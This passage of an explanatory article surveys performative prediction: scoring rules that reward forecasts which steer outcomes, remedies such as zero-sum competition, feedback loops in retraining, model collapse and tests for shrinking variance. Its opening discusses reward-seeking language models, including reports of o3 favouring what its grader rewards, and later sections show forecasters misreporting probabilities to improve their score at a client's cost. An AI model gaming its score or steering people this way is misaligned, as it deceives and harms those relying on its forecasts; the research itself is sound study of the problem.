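In these experiments steering spreads through luck, copying and correlation, but other researchers ask which training set-ups produce language models that deliberately aim at their score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and separates it from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through unintended behaviour, whether or not it reasons about reward. The unit-test failures are reward-hacking without reward-seeking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which reinforcement learning made a trait more common because it tended to accompany well-rewarded actions, even though the trait itself did not affect the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, explains mathematically why traits spread in this way.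 It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. The experimental evidence is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in a training run gave more weight to what they had learned their grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

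A model that aimed at a high forecasting score would have a reason to steer whenever its forecasts affected people. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that this could happen even if the model had learned only from historical data, which it could not influence. If it had learned to choose forecasts by their expected score, it might start to steer once it was deployed. Competition between companies could have an effect similar to that of population-based training if customers keep buying whichever forecasts turn out most accurate.

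### Which forecast scores best

Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, knows how people will respond to every possible forecast and picks the one with the best expected score. Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that this will be an honest forecast, because the forecast affects the outcome.

Suppose publishing a forecast of 50 per cent would make an event's probability 50 per cent, and publishing a forecast of 95 per cent would make it 95 per cent. Under the quadratic score, which penalises squared error, a correct forecast p has an expected loss equal to the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p). The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 50 per cent forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95 per cent forecast. The forecaster could honestly publish either, but the expected loss is about 80 per cent lower for the 95 per cent forecast, which makes the event nearly certain.

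*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards some correct forecasts more than others. Under any such rule, the expected score of a correct forecast is a strictly convex function of its probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of this function bends upwards, so its highest point over any range is at one end. When several forecasts would each be correct if made, the one with the best expected score must give the event either the lowest or the highest probability.

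In their example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the chance of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The forecasts that come true are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The quadratic score gives these expected losses:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss |
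|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent score equally well, so the score does not distinguish a calm town from a panicking one. The newspaper minimises its expected loss by instead announcing that a run is certain, which causes one about 94.6 per cent of the time. This forecast overstates the probability of a run by more than five percentage points, but it still scores better than any forecast that matches the probability it produces.

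The same thing happened with the two groups of people in *Performative Prediction*, where the best forecast was 83.3 per cent and the true rate 76.7 per cent. A small calculation shows why this is so common. Suppose that a forecast of 70 per cent would come true, and that each extra point on the forecast raises the true rate by a quarter of a point. If the forecaster says 71 per cent, the true rate rises to 70.25 per cent. The forecast is now wrong by 0.0075, but the score uses the square of this error, which is only about 0.00006. The variance of the outcome falls by 0.001, about 18 times as much. Near a forecast that comes true, a small exaggeration adds almost no squared error, but it changes the variance roughly in proportion to its size.

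The forecaster gains nothing from a small exaggeration when the forecast is exactly 50 per cent, where variance peaks, or when people do not react to small changes in the forecast. Both are rare coincidences. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, if people's responses vary smoothly and randomly, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from it, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero or one.

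Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calculates how far the best forecast departs from the truth in a simple case. Let p be the chance of the event without any influence, and suppose that publishing q changes it to αq + (1 − α)p. Under the quadratic score, if α is below 0.5, the best forecast is

q = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1. When p is 0.7 and α is 0.25, the best forecast is 80 per cent. The event then happens 72.5 per cent of the time, and the expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.205. When α is 0.5, the best forecast is 100 per cent. The event happens 85 per cent of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.15.

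The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. Chan also considers events for which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, supporters of a candidate whom everyone expects to win may stay at home on election day. In that model, the forecaster does best by reporting a chance closer to 50 per cent than the true one, which is still misreporting to make the outcome more predictable.

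Even modest influence can produce sizeable errors. For yes-or-no events with a response like Chan's, calculations by Oesterheld and colleagues imply that the best forecast under the quadratic score can differ from the resulting chance by up to α/2, and their simulations reached this limit for values of α up to 0.5. For example, if a ten-point rise in the forecast moves the chance by only one point, the forecast can be wrong by five points. They also simulated 948 randomly generated responses with five possible outcomes, and the average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but the correlation was only 0.31. Random responses are a poor guide to how a real public would behave, so these figures suggest only that the errors need not be tiny.

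### Penalties, audits and conditional forecasts

One possible remedy is a better scoring rule. For yes-or-no events, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as desired. Such rules are impractical because they must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might stand to win millions for precision near 67 per cent and only cents near 50 per cent. A model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the rule gave little reward for accuracy. If several forecasts would each come true if made, such a rule would also still favour either the lowest or the highest of them. For events with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily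 small.

Chan considers audits that are more likely to catch a dishonest forecaster when the lie is larger. In the example above, an expected fine equal to the squared distance between q and p would reduce the best forecast from 80 to about 73 per cent. No finite fine would bring it down to 70. A fixed salary combined with the fine would do so, because the score would no longer reward steering. This may suit a human expert, but Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm. The auditor would also need some idea of the true chance, which the forecast was supposed to supply.

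A forecaster can also state what would happen under each possible response. In an epidemic, a forecast of many infections may lead the government to impose social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever the government decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

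Forecasting every option correctly may not give the best score. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. A client chooses between option A, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and option B, which succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest about both, the client picks A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster forecasts B correctly but claims that A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the client picks B and the expected squared error falls to 0.1875. The forecaster's score improves, but the client's chance of success is halved. Nobody discovers the lie, because the client never tries A.

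They also construct cases in which a false forecast for the option the client does take gets the best score. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule can exclude such cases for every way a client might respond, unless it gives all forecasts the same score.

One remedy is to stop penalizing the forecaster for the variance in outcomes and count only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. The scorer has to estimate this squared gap from repeated cases. Suppose the forecast for an option was 80 per cent and it succeeded in 70 of 100 cases. The raw squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01. The observed rate would vary randomly even if the forecast were right, so the scorer subtracts an estimate of that variation, 0.7 × 0.3/99, or about 0.002. This leaves an estimated squared gap of about 0.008.

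With this scoring method, a correct forecast of 50 per cent does as well as a correct forecast of 95 per cent, and making outcomes more uniform no longer improves the score. In the client's case, the forecaster gains nothing by lying about A, but lying lowers its score only if clients sometimes try A anyway. The method needs at least two cases for each option under the same forecast, so it cannot score a one-off event such as a run on a particular bank. It also gives no credit for telling people apart unless the scorer estimates the gap separately for each kind of person. Otherwise, a forecaster could get a perfect score by giving everyone the average.

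### Forecasters in competition

Hudson keeps the ordinary scoring rules but has two or more forecasters compete. Each one's final score is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the client towards an option that is easier to predict, everyone's forecasts for that option improve equally, so the differences between their scores stay the same.

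Suppose two forecasters advise the client in the last example, who believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one falsely gives A a 20 per cent chance of success and the other honestly reports 50 per cent, the client picks A. The liar's expected squared error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so their final scores are −0.09 and +0.09 respectively. Exaggerating B's chances would also backfire, because the client would choose B and expose the error.

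Hudson proved that, in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the client ends up with the option it would prefer if it knew the true chances, and every forecaster reports that option's chances honestly. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. Among scoring systems that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum systems can guarantee this result. An ordinary accuracy target is therefore unlikely to produce honesty by accident.

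In population-based training, each learner has its own environment and keeps the benefit of steering it, so competition spreads the behaviour. Hudson's forecasters, by contrast, all face the same outcome and share any benefit equally, so none gains an advantage over the others. Context swapping works on a similar principle, since it passes the benefit to a rival.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. The training procedure accounted for how each forecast would affect the user's choice, to make steering as easy as possible to learn. Models trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about the options that users chose, but they became less accurate about the options as a whole, and users stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the results for users kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed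 steering from models that had already learned it. One version, which scored two differing forecasts from the same model against each other, removed it faster than training without any opportunity to steer.

These results come from an artificial environment, and the proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. The list of options also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what to order at each. A forecaster could still influence the choice of dish, for instance by predicting that the professor will not enjoy the meal, which might lead the professor to order something cheaper.

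A simpler approach is to avoid optimising the forecast's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a forecaster who repeatedly fits the latest data, treating those data as given, will under suitable conditions settle on a forecast that comes true. Which such forecast it settles on then depends on the starting point, not the score. In the bank example, a newspaper that kept updating its forecast to the latest observed rate would settle at 10 per cent if it began below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it began above.

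## How repeated retraining narrows outcomes without any incentive

A forecaster who keeps fitting the latest data, like the newspaper that updates its forecast of a bank run, can make outcomes more uniform without trying to steer anyone. This happens if people partly follow the forecasts and the forecaster then trains on what they did.

Suppose a property website trains a model on past sales and displays an estimated price for every home. Some buyers and sellers agree on a price close to the estimate. Their sales enter the records, and the website trains its next model on them. Each cycle moves the recorded prices closer to the model's estimates. Similar loops arise when police departments use past records to decide where to patrol and those patrols add to the records, and when recommenders learn from clicks on their own recommendations.

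### The arithmetic of copying

Take a group of homes that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that it always estimates their average price. In each round, a randomly chosen share p of the recorded prices changes to the estimate. The average stays the same, give or take chance, because high prices are as likely to change as low ones. The changed prices now lie exactly at the average and the others stay where they were, so the variance falls to 1 − p times its previous value. The next round shrinks what remains in the same proportion. After t rounds,

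residual variance = (1 − p)ᵗ × residual variance at the start.

If p is 0.3, about a third of the variance is left after three rounds. The table assumes that prices initially follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $10,000.

| Rounds | Variance left | Standard deviation | Prices within $1,000 of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $10,000 | 8% |
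| 1 | 70% | $8,400 | 36% |
| 2 | 49% | $7,000 | 55% |
| 3 | 34% | $5,900 | 68% |

The website has published the same honest estimate throughout, and its mean squared error has fallen by two-thirds.

The narrowing compounds only if each round starts from the results of the previous one, as it would if people kept their habits. If every round instead brings new sellers with their own opinions, and 30 per cent of them copy the estimate, the variance drops to 70 per cent of its original level and stays there.

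Copying makes different groups more alike when the model can't tell them apart. If the model can distinguish $200,000 homes from $300,000 homes, its estimates preserve the gap between them, and only the spread within each group shrinks. If it estimates $250,000 for both and p is 0.3, the gap between their average prices falls from $100,000 to $34,300 in three rounds.

### Collapse and spread

People who follow a forecast rarely copy it exactly. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes their behaviour with two numbers. Usage, p, is the probability that a person follows the forecast. Adherence, s, is the variance of followers' outcomes around the forecast, divided by the model's current mean squared error. Despite the name, a low s means that people follow closely.

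If the forecasts stay at the group average, the share 1 − p who don't follow them keep their old variance, and the share p who do have s times as much. Each round therefore multiplies the residual variance by 1 − p + ps, which is below 1 when s is below 1 and above 1 when s is above 1. When s is above 1, followers scatter more widely than the model's past errors, so the next model's errors are larger and the next followers scatter more widely still.

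Veprikov and colleagues proved a more general result about the density of the errors, the curve that shows how common errors of each size are. In the simplest version, a factor ψ makes the curve narrower around zero and taller, without otherwise changing its shape. When ψ reaches 2, every error is half its original size and the density at zero has doubled. If ψ grows without limit, all the errors shrink to zero. If ψ shrinks to zero, the errors spread until any fixed range contains almost none of them. If ψ settles at some other value, the errors stop changing.

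The theorem assumes that a suitable ψ exists and shows what follows, so it does not predict which of these will happen in a particular system. Veprikov and colleagues estimate ψ from data rather than deriving it from usage and adherence. To do this, they track the density of errors at zero. They also track the even moments, which are the averages of the errors' second, fourth and higher even powers. When ψ is 2, the average squared error is a quarter of its original value and the average fourth power is a sixteenth.

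### Error density at zero as a warning sign

An analyst can estimate the density at zero from the share of errors that fall within a small distance of zero. In the table above, the share within $1,000 rises from 8 to 36 per cent after one round, while the standard deviation falls by only 16 per cent. The density therefore gives an early sign that some people are copying the forecast exactly. It is less sensitive when everyone moves a little towards the forecast. If all prices moved 30 per cent of the way, the share within $1,000 would rise only from 8 to 11 per cent, but the standard deviation would fall by 30 per cent, so both measures are worth tracking.

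Either figure would also change if the model got better. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, suggests watching a simple baseline model, retrained the same way each time. Such a model has little room to improve, so if its score keeps rising, the data have probably become easier to predict. The cause could still be something other than a feedback loop, such as a calmer housing market.

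### What the simulations found

Khritankov tested the loop on real house prices from Boston, with simulated users. The first model trained on 30 per cent of the homes. Each new sale then replaced the oldest one in the records, and the model was refitted at regular intervals. Its R², the share of the variance in prices that it explained, rose towards the maximum of 1. Testing on sales that the model had not trained on normally guards against inflated scores, but it failed to here because those sales also included prices that users had taken from earlier estimates.

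The score rose faster when more users followed the estimates. When fewer than half did, it sometimes stalled or fell. With usage (p) at 0.75, a linear model's score approached 1 if s was below 1.25, but the score of a model built from decision trees did so only if s was below 0.5. Khritankov suggests checking for a loop whenever p could exceed 0.5 and s could be below 1, but in these results the risky range depends on the model.

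Veprikov and colleagues ran their experiments on 2,000 synthetic cases with ten features each. In one dataset the outcome was a linear function of the features plus random noise, and in the other the relationship was curved. They fitted linear models, repeated each experiment ten times, and varied usage and adherence. Three settings show the range of results:

| Usage p | Adherence s | Factor per round from 1 − p + ps | Errors in the experiments |
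|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapsed towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Stayed almost the same |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Spread ever more widely |

The experiments agree with the simple formula. The middle row is not very reassuring, though, because if copied outcomes persist, a factor of 0.99 per round removes almost two-thirds of the variance over a hundred rounds.

The distribution of errors began as a bell curve but soon lost that shape. The researchers think it became a mixture of two or more bell curves, as one would expect when some outcomes follow the forecast and others don't.

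These experiments show that the mechanism works under controlled conditions, but not how common it is. The data were synthetic, the models were linear, and usage and adherence stayed fixed during each run. Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change how closely they follow a system, or follow some forecasts more than others. In *On the Properties of the Limit Set*, Veprikov and Khritankov (2025) later studied when conclusions about a simple system carry over to a similar one with more features.

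### When a good record attracts more followers

People may well rely more on a system as its published accuracy improves. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, modelled this for Zillow, an American property website that displays an estimated value for each home. In their model, people set a price by giving the estimate a weight α and their own valuation a weight 1 − α, and α increases as the website's reported error falls. But the website measures its error against sale prices, which the estimate has already influenced.

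In one hypothetical example, homes are worth about $1 million and a website publishes estimates of their value. People's own valuations have a typical error of $10,000, and the website reports an error of $20,000 before it publishes any estimates. After publication, people give the estimate a weight of 20 per cent. This pulls sale prices towards the estimate and cuts the reported error to $16,000, so people raise the weight to 28 per cent. The process ends with a weight of 50 per cent and a reported error of $10,000. The true error, measured against what the homes would be worth without the website's influence, is still at least $18,700.

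If the website starts with a reported error of about $14,000, the process continues until people rely on the estimate completely, the reported error falls to zero, and sale prices lose their connection to the homes' true value. The more accurate algorithm causes this complete collapse because people trust it more at the start.

Malik and Manzoor also measured two links of this loop in real data. Using changes to Zillow's algorithm, they estimated that raising a home's displayed value by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by $1,500, a reliance of 15 per cent. A $10,000 higher sale price was associated with increases of at least $2,000 in Zillow's estimates for about 25 similar homes. In their model, a constant reliance of 15 per cent would reduce the variance of prices for the same home by 28 per cent. The measurements do not show that reliance has been growing or that the housing market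 is heading for collapse.

### Generative models trained on their own output

Models that generate text or images can similarly produce less varied output when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Researchers call this model collapse, although *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of the term, some of them conflicting, and argues that popular accounts exaggerate the threat. The loss is partly due to chance, because a model's output is a finite sample that will leave out some rare words, and the next model cannot learn a word that is missing from its training text.

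*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured this loss in OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, and in a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each generation trained on a new text that mixed the previous model's output with fresh human writing. The table shows how many of the original rare words remained in the training text at the end.

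| Fresh human text | Word model, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

For the word model, a calculation that only redrew words at random predicted these losses to within three percentage points. OPT-125m lost less, probably because every generation started from the same pretrained model, which had already learned many rare words.

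*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023), an early study, concluded that fresh data could slow the loss of diversity but not stop it. In Le's experiments, any share of fresh data stopped the decline, but a small share did so only after much diversity had been lost. Keeping old data helps further. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a model that fits a bell curve to all the data collected so far. They proved that the model eventually reaches the true curve if each new batch contains a constant share of real data, however small. Progress slows once more than half of each batch is generated, and becomes extremely slow as the real share approaches zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. A small share of human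 text may therefore be enough to preserve diversity in the long run but far too little to preserve it over the next few generations of models.

These results assume that human writing is independent of language models, but people increasingly write with their help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models authors who share one writing assistant. If every author gives the assistant's style a weight of 80 per cent and their own preferred style 20 per cent, the differences between their writing styles shrink to a fifth of the differences between their preferences. Retraining the assistant on their text changes the style they converge towards, but not the size of the remaining differences. In this model, sharing an assistant makes writing more uniform even without retraining. Assistants personalised to each author can preserve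 more variety.

Evidence from real users is suggestive but mixed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of messages from about 167,000 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. On their main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in diversity turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

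## Measuring a fall in spread, and why ordinary drift alarms miss it

The mixed results from ChatGPT users show how much a finding of lost diversity can depend on the choice of data and measure. Companies already run automatic alarms for changes in their data, but many are designed to catch a model that is getting worse. A system that makes people easier to predict scores better, so an analyst who suspects this effect has to measure spread directly.

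### Choosing a measure

Outcome variance suits quantities such as prices and journey times, and anyone with the records can calculate it. It combines the differences between people with the variation in each person's own behaviour, so it can stay the same when one rises and the other falls. In the earlier example of cooking and football fans, it stayed at 0.25 while each fan became almost perfectly regular.

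Residual variance is more closely tied to the score, but nobody can observe it directly. An analyst can estimate it by finding pairs of cases with nearly identical recorded characteristics and taking half the average squared difference between their outcomes, or by retraining a simple baseline model for each period, as Khritankov suggests, and comparing its errors across periods on cases left out of training. The list of characteristics has to stay the same across periods, because recording one more can lower the residual variance even if nobody behaves differently.

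For categories such as film genres, analysts can calculate entropy for each person separately or for everyone's choices pooled together. They can also measure the overlap between two people, meaning the share of their viewing that matches. Suppose a service has two viewers who watch equal amounts:

| What the two viewers watch | Entropy of each viewer | Pooled entropy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
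| One only cooking, the other only football | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| Both half cooking, half football | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Both only cooking | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

If the viewers go from the first row to the second, they become identical, but pooled entropy stays the same and each viewer's own entropy rises. Of these measures, only overlap shows the homogenisation. However, overlap is just as high for two people who share the same varied tastes as for two who watch only cooking.

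Entropy estimates also come out too low when there are few observations. A viewer who chooses equally among four genres has a true entropy of 2 bits, but an estimate from only four clicks averages about 1.3 bits. If people click less in the second period, their tastes will seem to have narrowed. Comparing the same number of clicks per person in both periods avoids this.

Concentration describes items or places instead of people. A common measure is the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two randomly chosen journeys use the same road, or that two randomly chosen crimes happened on the same street. If 100 roads carry equal traffic, the figure is 0.01. If one road carries half the traffic and the other 99 split the rest equally, it is about 0.25.

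This measure doesn't capture who uses what. A hundred films could have equal audiences because every viewer watches all of them, or because each film has its own separate audience. The measure also depends on how finely the data is grouped. If crime reports within each district shift to a single street, the district totals won't change.

### Tests for comparing two periods

The simplest comparison is the variance ratio, the later variance divided by the earlier one. The classical F test checks whether this ratio is further from 1 than chance would explain, assuming the data follow a bell curve. Banga and Fox (2013), in *Bonett's Method*, a paper for the statistical software company Minitab, warn that the test is too sensitive to this assumption for most practical uses. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts can compare the shares of yeses instead of testing the variance, because the share determines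 the variance.

In 1960 the statistician Howard Levene proposed a test that tolerates unusual data much better. It replaces each value with its distance from its group's average, then uses a standard test for a difference in means to compare the groups' average distances. Morton Brown and Alan Forsythe improved Levene's test in 1974 by measuring distances from the median.

Suppose five viewers watch 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours a week, and later 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. Their average distance from the median of 6 falls from 2.4 to 1.2 hours. With only five viewers, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

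Levene's test can also show whether giving people a number makes their judgements more alike. *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2009) describes an experiment in which mock jurors awarded damages after receiving different kinds of guidance. Awards for severe injuries varied most among jurors who had no guidance or knew only the average award, while awards for minor injuries varied most among jurors who knew of an upper limit. Giving people a number can therefore fail to narrow their judgements, or even make them vary more.

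If spread is shrinking gradually, a test for a trend across successive periods is more likely to detect it than a test for any difference between them. Gastwirth and colleagues recommend fitting a line through the average distances and testing its slope. They applied this to eyesight measurements whose spread grew as blur increased. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the true spread were constant, was 0.00124 with the Brown-Forsythe test and 0.00024 with the trend test.

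The Brown-Forsythe test has weaknesses too. Banga and Fox cite a finding that in small samples its chance of detecting a difference can stay well below 100 per cent, however large the difference is.

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The analyst pools the cases from both periods, shuffles the labels "before" and "after" thousands of times, and recalculates the variance ratio each time. If 2 per cent of the shuffles show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain that the error rate is exact only if shuffling leaves the distribution of the data unchanged when the hypothesis being tested is true. Equal variances alone do not guarantee this.

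For example, suppose journey times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes in both periods, but the average rises from 20 to 40 minutes. Shuffling mixes short and long journeys into a two-humped distribution, whose variance fluctuates less, relative to its size, than a bell curve's. The shuffled ratios stay too close to 1, so the real ratio looks unusual too often. With large, equal samples, a test meant to have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would have a rate of about 24 per cent.

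The usual remedy is to divide the statistic by its estimated standard error, recalculated after each shuffle. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) shows that this gives the test the right error rate in large samples and keeps it exact when the two distributions are identical.

Analysts with many variables can use more general tests. A classifier test trains a model to guess which period each case came from. If the model does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the periods differ. A kernel test uses a formula to score how similar any two cases are, then checks whether cases from the same period are more similar to each other than to cases from the other period.

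These tests respond to any kind of change, including a wider spread, so a positive result does not establish narrowing. They can also be weak at detecting narrowing. If a bell curve's variance falls by 10 per cent around the same average, the best possible classifier will correctly guess which period a case came from only 51.3 per cent of the time. It would need more than 4,000 test cases for that accuracy to be statistically significant.

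### How many cases a comparison needs

Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of the variance ratio, because its errors are roughly symmetrical. A formula in Banga and Fox gives its standard error. In large samples of n cases per period, it is approximately

√(2(κ − 1)/n),

where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has a kurtosis of 9.

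A 10 per cent fall in variance lowers its natural logarithm by 0.105. To be significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level, this change has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

| Data | Cases per period | Standard error | Is an observed 10% fall significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1,000 | 0.063 | No |
| Bell curve | 2,000 | 0.045 | Yes |
| Kurtosis of 9 | 1,000 | 0.127 | No |
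| Kurtosis of 9 | 2,000 | 0.089 | No |
| Bell curve, ten cases from each of 100 people | 1,000 | 0.114 | No |

With a kurtosis of 9, the standard error doubles, so the comparison needs four times as many cases, or about 5,500 per period instead of 1,400. Kurtosis is also hard to estimate because it depends heavily on a few extreme values.

These figures are for an observed fall of 10 per cent. If the true fall is 10 per cent, the observed one will sometimes be smaller, so with 2,000 cases per period from a bell curve, the test would detect the true fall only about 65 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 2,800 cases per period.

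The last row of the table shows the effect of observing the same people repeatedly, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two outcomes from the same person. People who are far from average tend to stay there, so their repeated outcomes add little new information about spread. Here, the 1,000 cases give only about as much information as 300 independent ones. A dashboard that counts clicks instead of people will therefore make its estimates look far more precise than they are.

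Gastwirth and colleagues urge researchers to design studies so that observations are independent. This is rarely possible with records from a live service, but the analyst can treat each person as a single unit, for example by keeping all of a person's cases from one period together when shuffling labels. Following the same people through both periods can also reduce the error, because lasting differences between them partly cancel out in the comparison.

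### Looking repeatedly at live data

A company that tests its data every month risks a false alarm each time. If it runs a separate test on fresh data each month, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. Retesting all the accumulated data after each addition causes the same problem, though successive results are more alike. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, warns that ordinary p-values are unreliable for users who watch their results continuously.

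*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which the feature being studied had no effect. After the first 100 respondents, it tested the results after every ten more, up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced false positives far more often than the intended 5 per cent. P-values designed to remain valid at every test kept the rate below 5 per cent.

Clinical trials usually handle this problem by fixing in advance when the data will be examined. According to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), this is rarely feasible online. The alternative is a sequential test that anyone can check at any time, and many such tests work like a series of bets.

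Suppose that, before a navigation service was launched, half of all journeys took between 25 and 35 minutes. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after each new journey within this range and by 0.8 after each one outside it. If nothing has changed and the journeys are independent, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it.

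If 60 per cent of journeys now fall within the range, the score typically grows by about 2 per cent per journey and reaches 20 after roughly 150 journeys. For a bell curve centred on the range, that share corresponds to a 36 per cent fall in variance. A 10 per cent fall would put only 52.3 per cent of journeys within the range. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would be too far from 1, and the score would tend to shrink. Even with the best multipliers, the score would take about 2,900 journeys to reach 20.

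The guarantee assumes that exactly half of the earlier journeys fell within the range, but an analyst has only a sample of them. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a method that compares each new case with a fixed reference sample and adds a penalty for the sampling uncertainty. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also uses a fixed sample, and adjusts for the dependence that comes from reusing it.

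Some other sequential tests add each new case to the reference sample. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* points out that cases from after a change then start to look typical, which weakens the evidence of the change. These tests are especially likely to miss slow narrowing. If variance falls by 1 per cent a month, each month looks almost the same as the one before, but the total fall after a year is over 11 per cent. An analyst looking for slow narrowing should keep an untouched sample from before the system was launched.

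Operators can also monitor the variance itself. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) derives confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true variance at every look with a chosen probability. They apply to outcomes with a known minimum and maximum, and assume that the mean and variance stay constant as data arrive. A range that excludes the variance from before the launch indicates a change.

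### When unusual people leave

None of these tests shows whether people have changed or whether some have left, like the opera listeners who cancelled. The law of total variance can separate departures from changes in behaviour. Suppose a music service has 90 casual listeners, who average 5 hours a week with a variance of 4, and 30 devoted listeners, who average 15 hours with a variance of 16. Twenty devoted listeners with habits typical of their group then leave. Among the remaining listeners, the variance within each group later falls by a quarter, while each group's average stays the same.

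| | Average variance within groups | Variance between groups | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7.00 | 18.75 | 25.75 |
| After the departures | 5.20 | 9.00 | 14.20 |
| After the remaining listeners change | 3.90 | 9.00 | 12.90 |

Outcome variance has halved, but departures account for 11.55 points of the 12.85-point fall and changed behaviour for only 1.30. As with the steering term, this split depends on the order of the calculation. Changed behaviour accounts for 1.75 points if the analyst applies it first.

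An analyst who doesn't know the groups can still make this split by recalculating the first period's variance using only the listeners who stayed, which here gives 14.20. The fall from 25.75 to 14.20 comes from departures, and the fall from 14.20 to 12.90 comes from changes among those who stayed. Listeners who joined between the two periods need a separate calculation.

The split does not show who was responsible. If its recommendations drove the devoted listeners away, the service has still narrowed its own data. The people who left may be the ones it harmed most, and any later survey of its users will miss them.

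### Why error-based alarms stay silent

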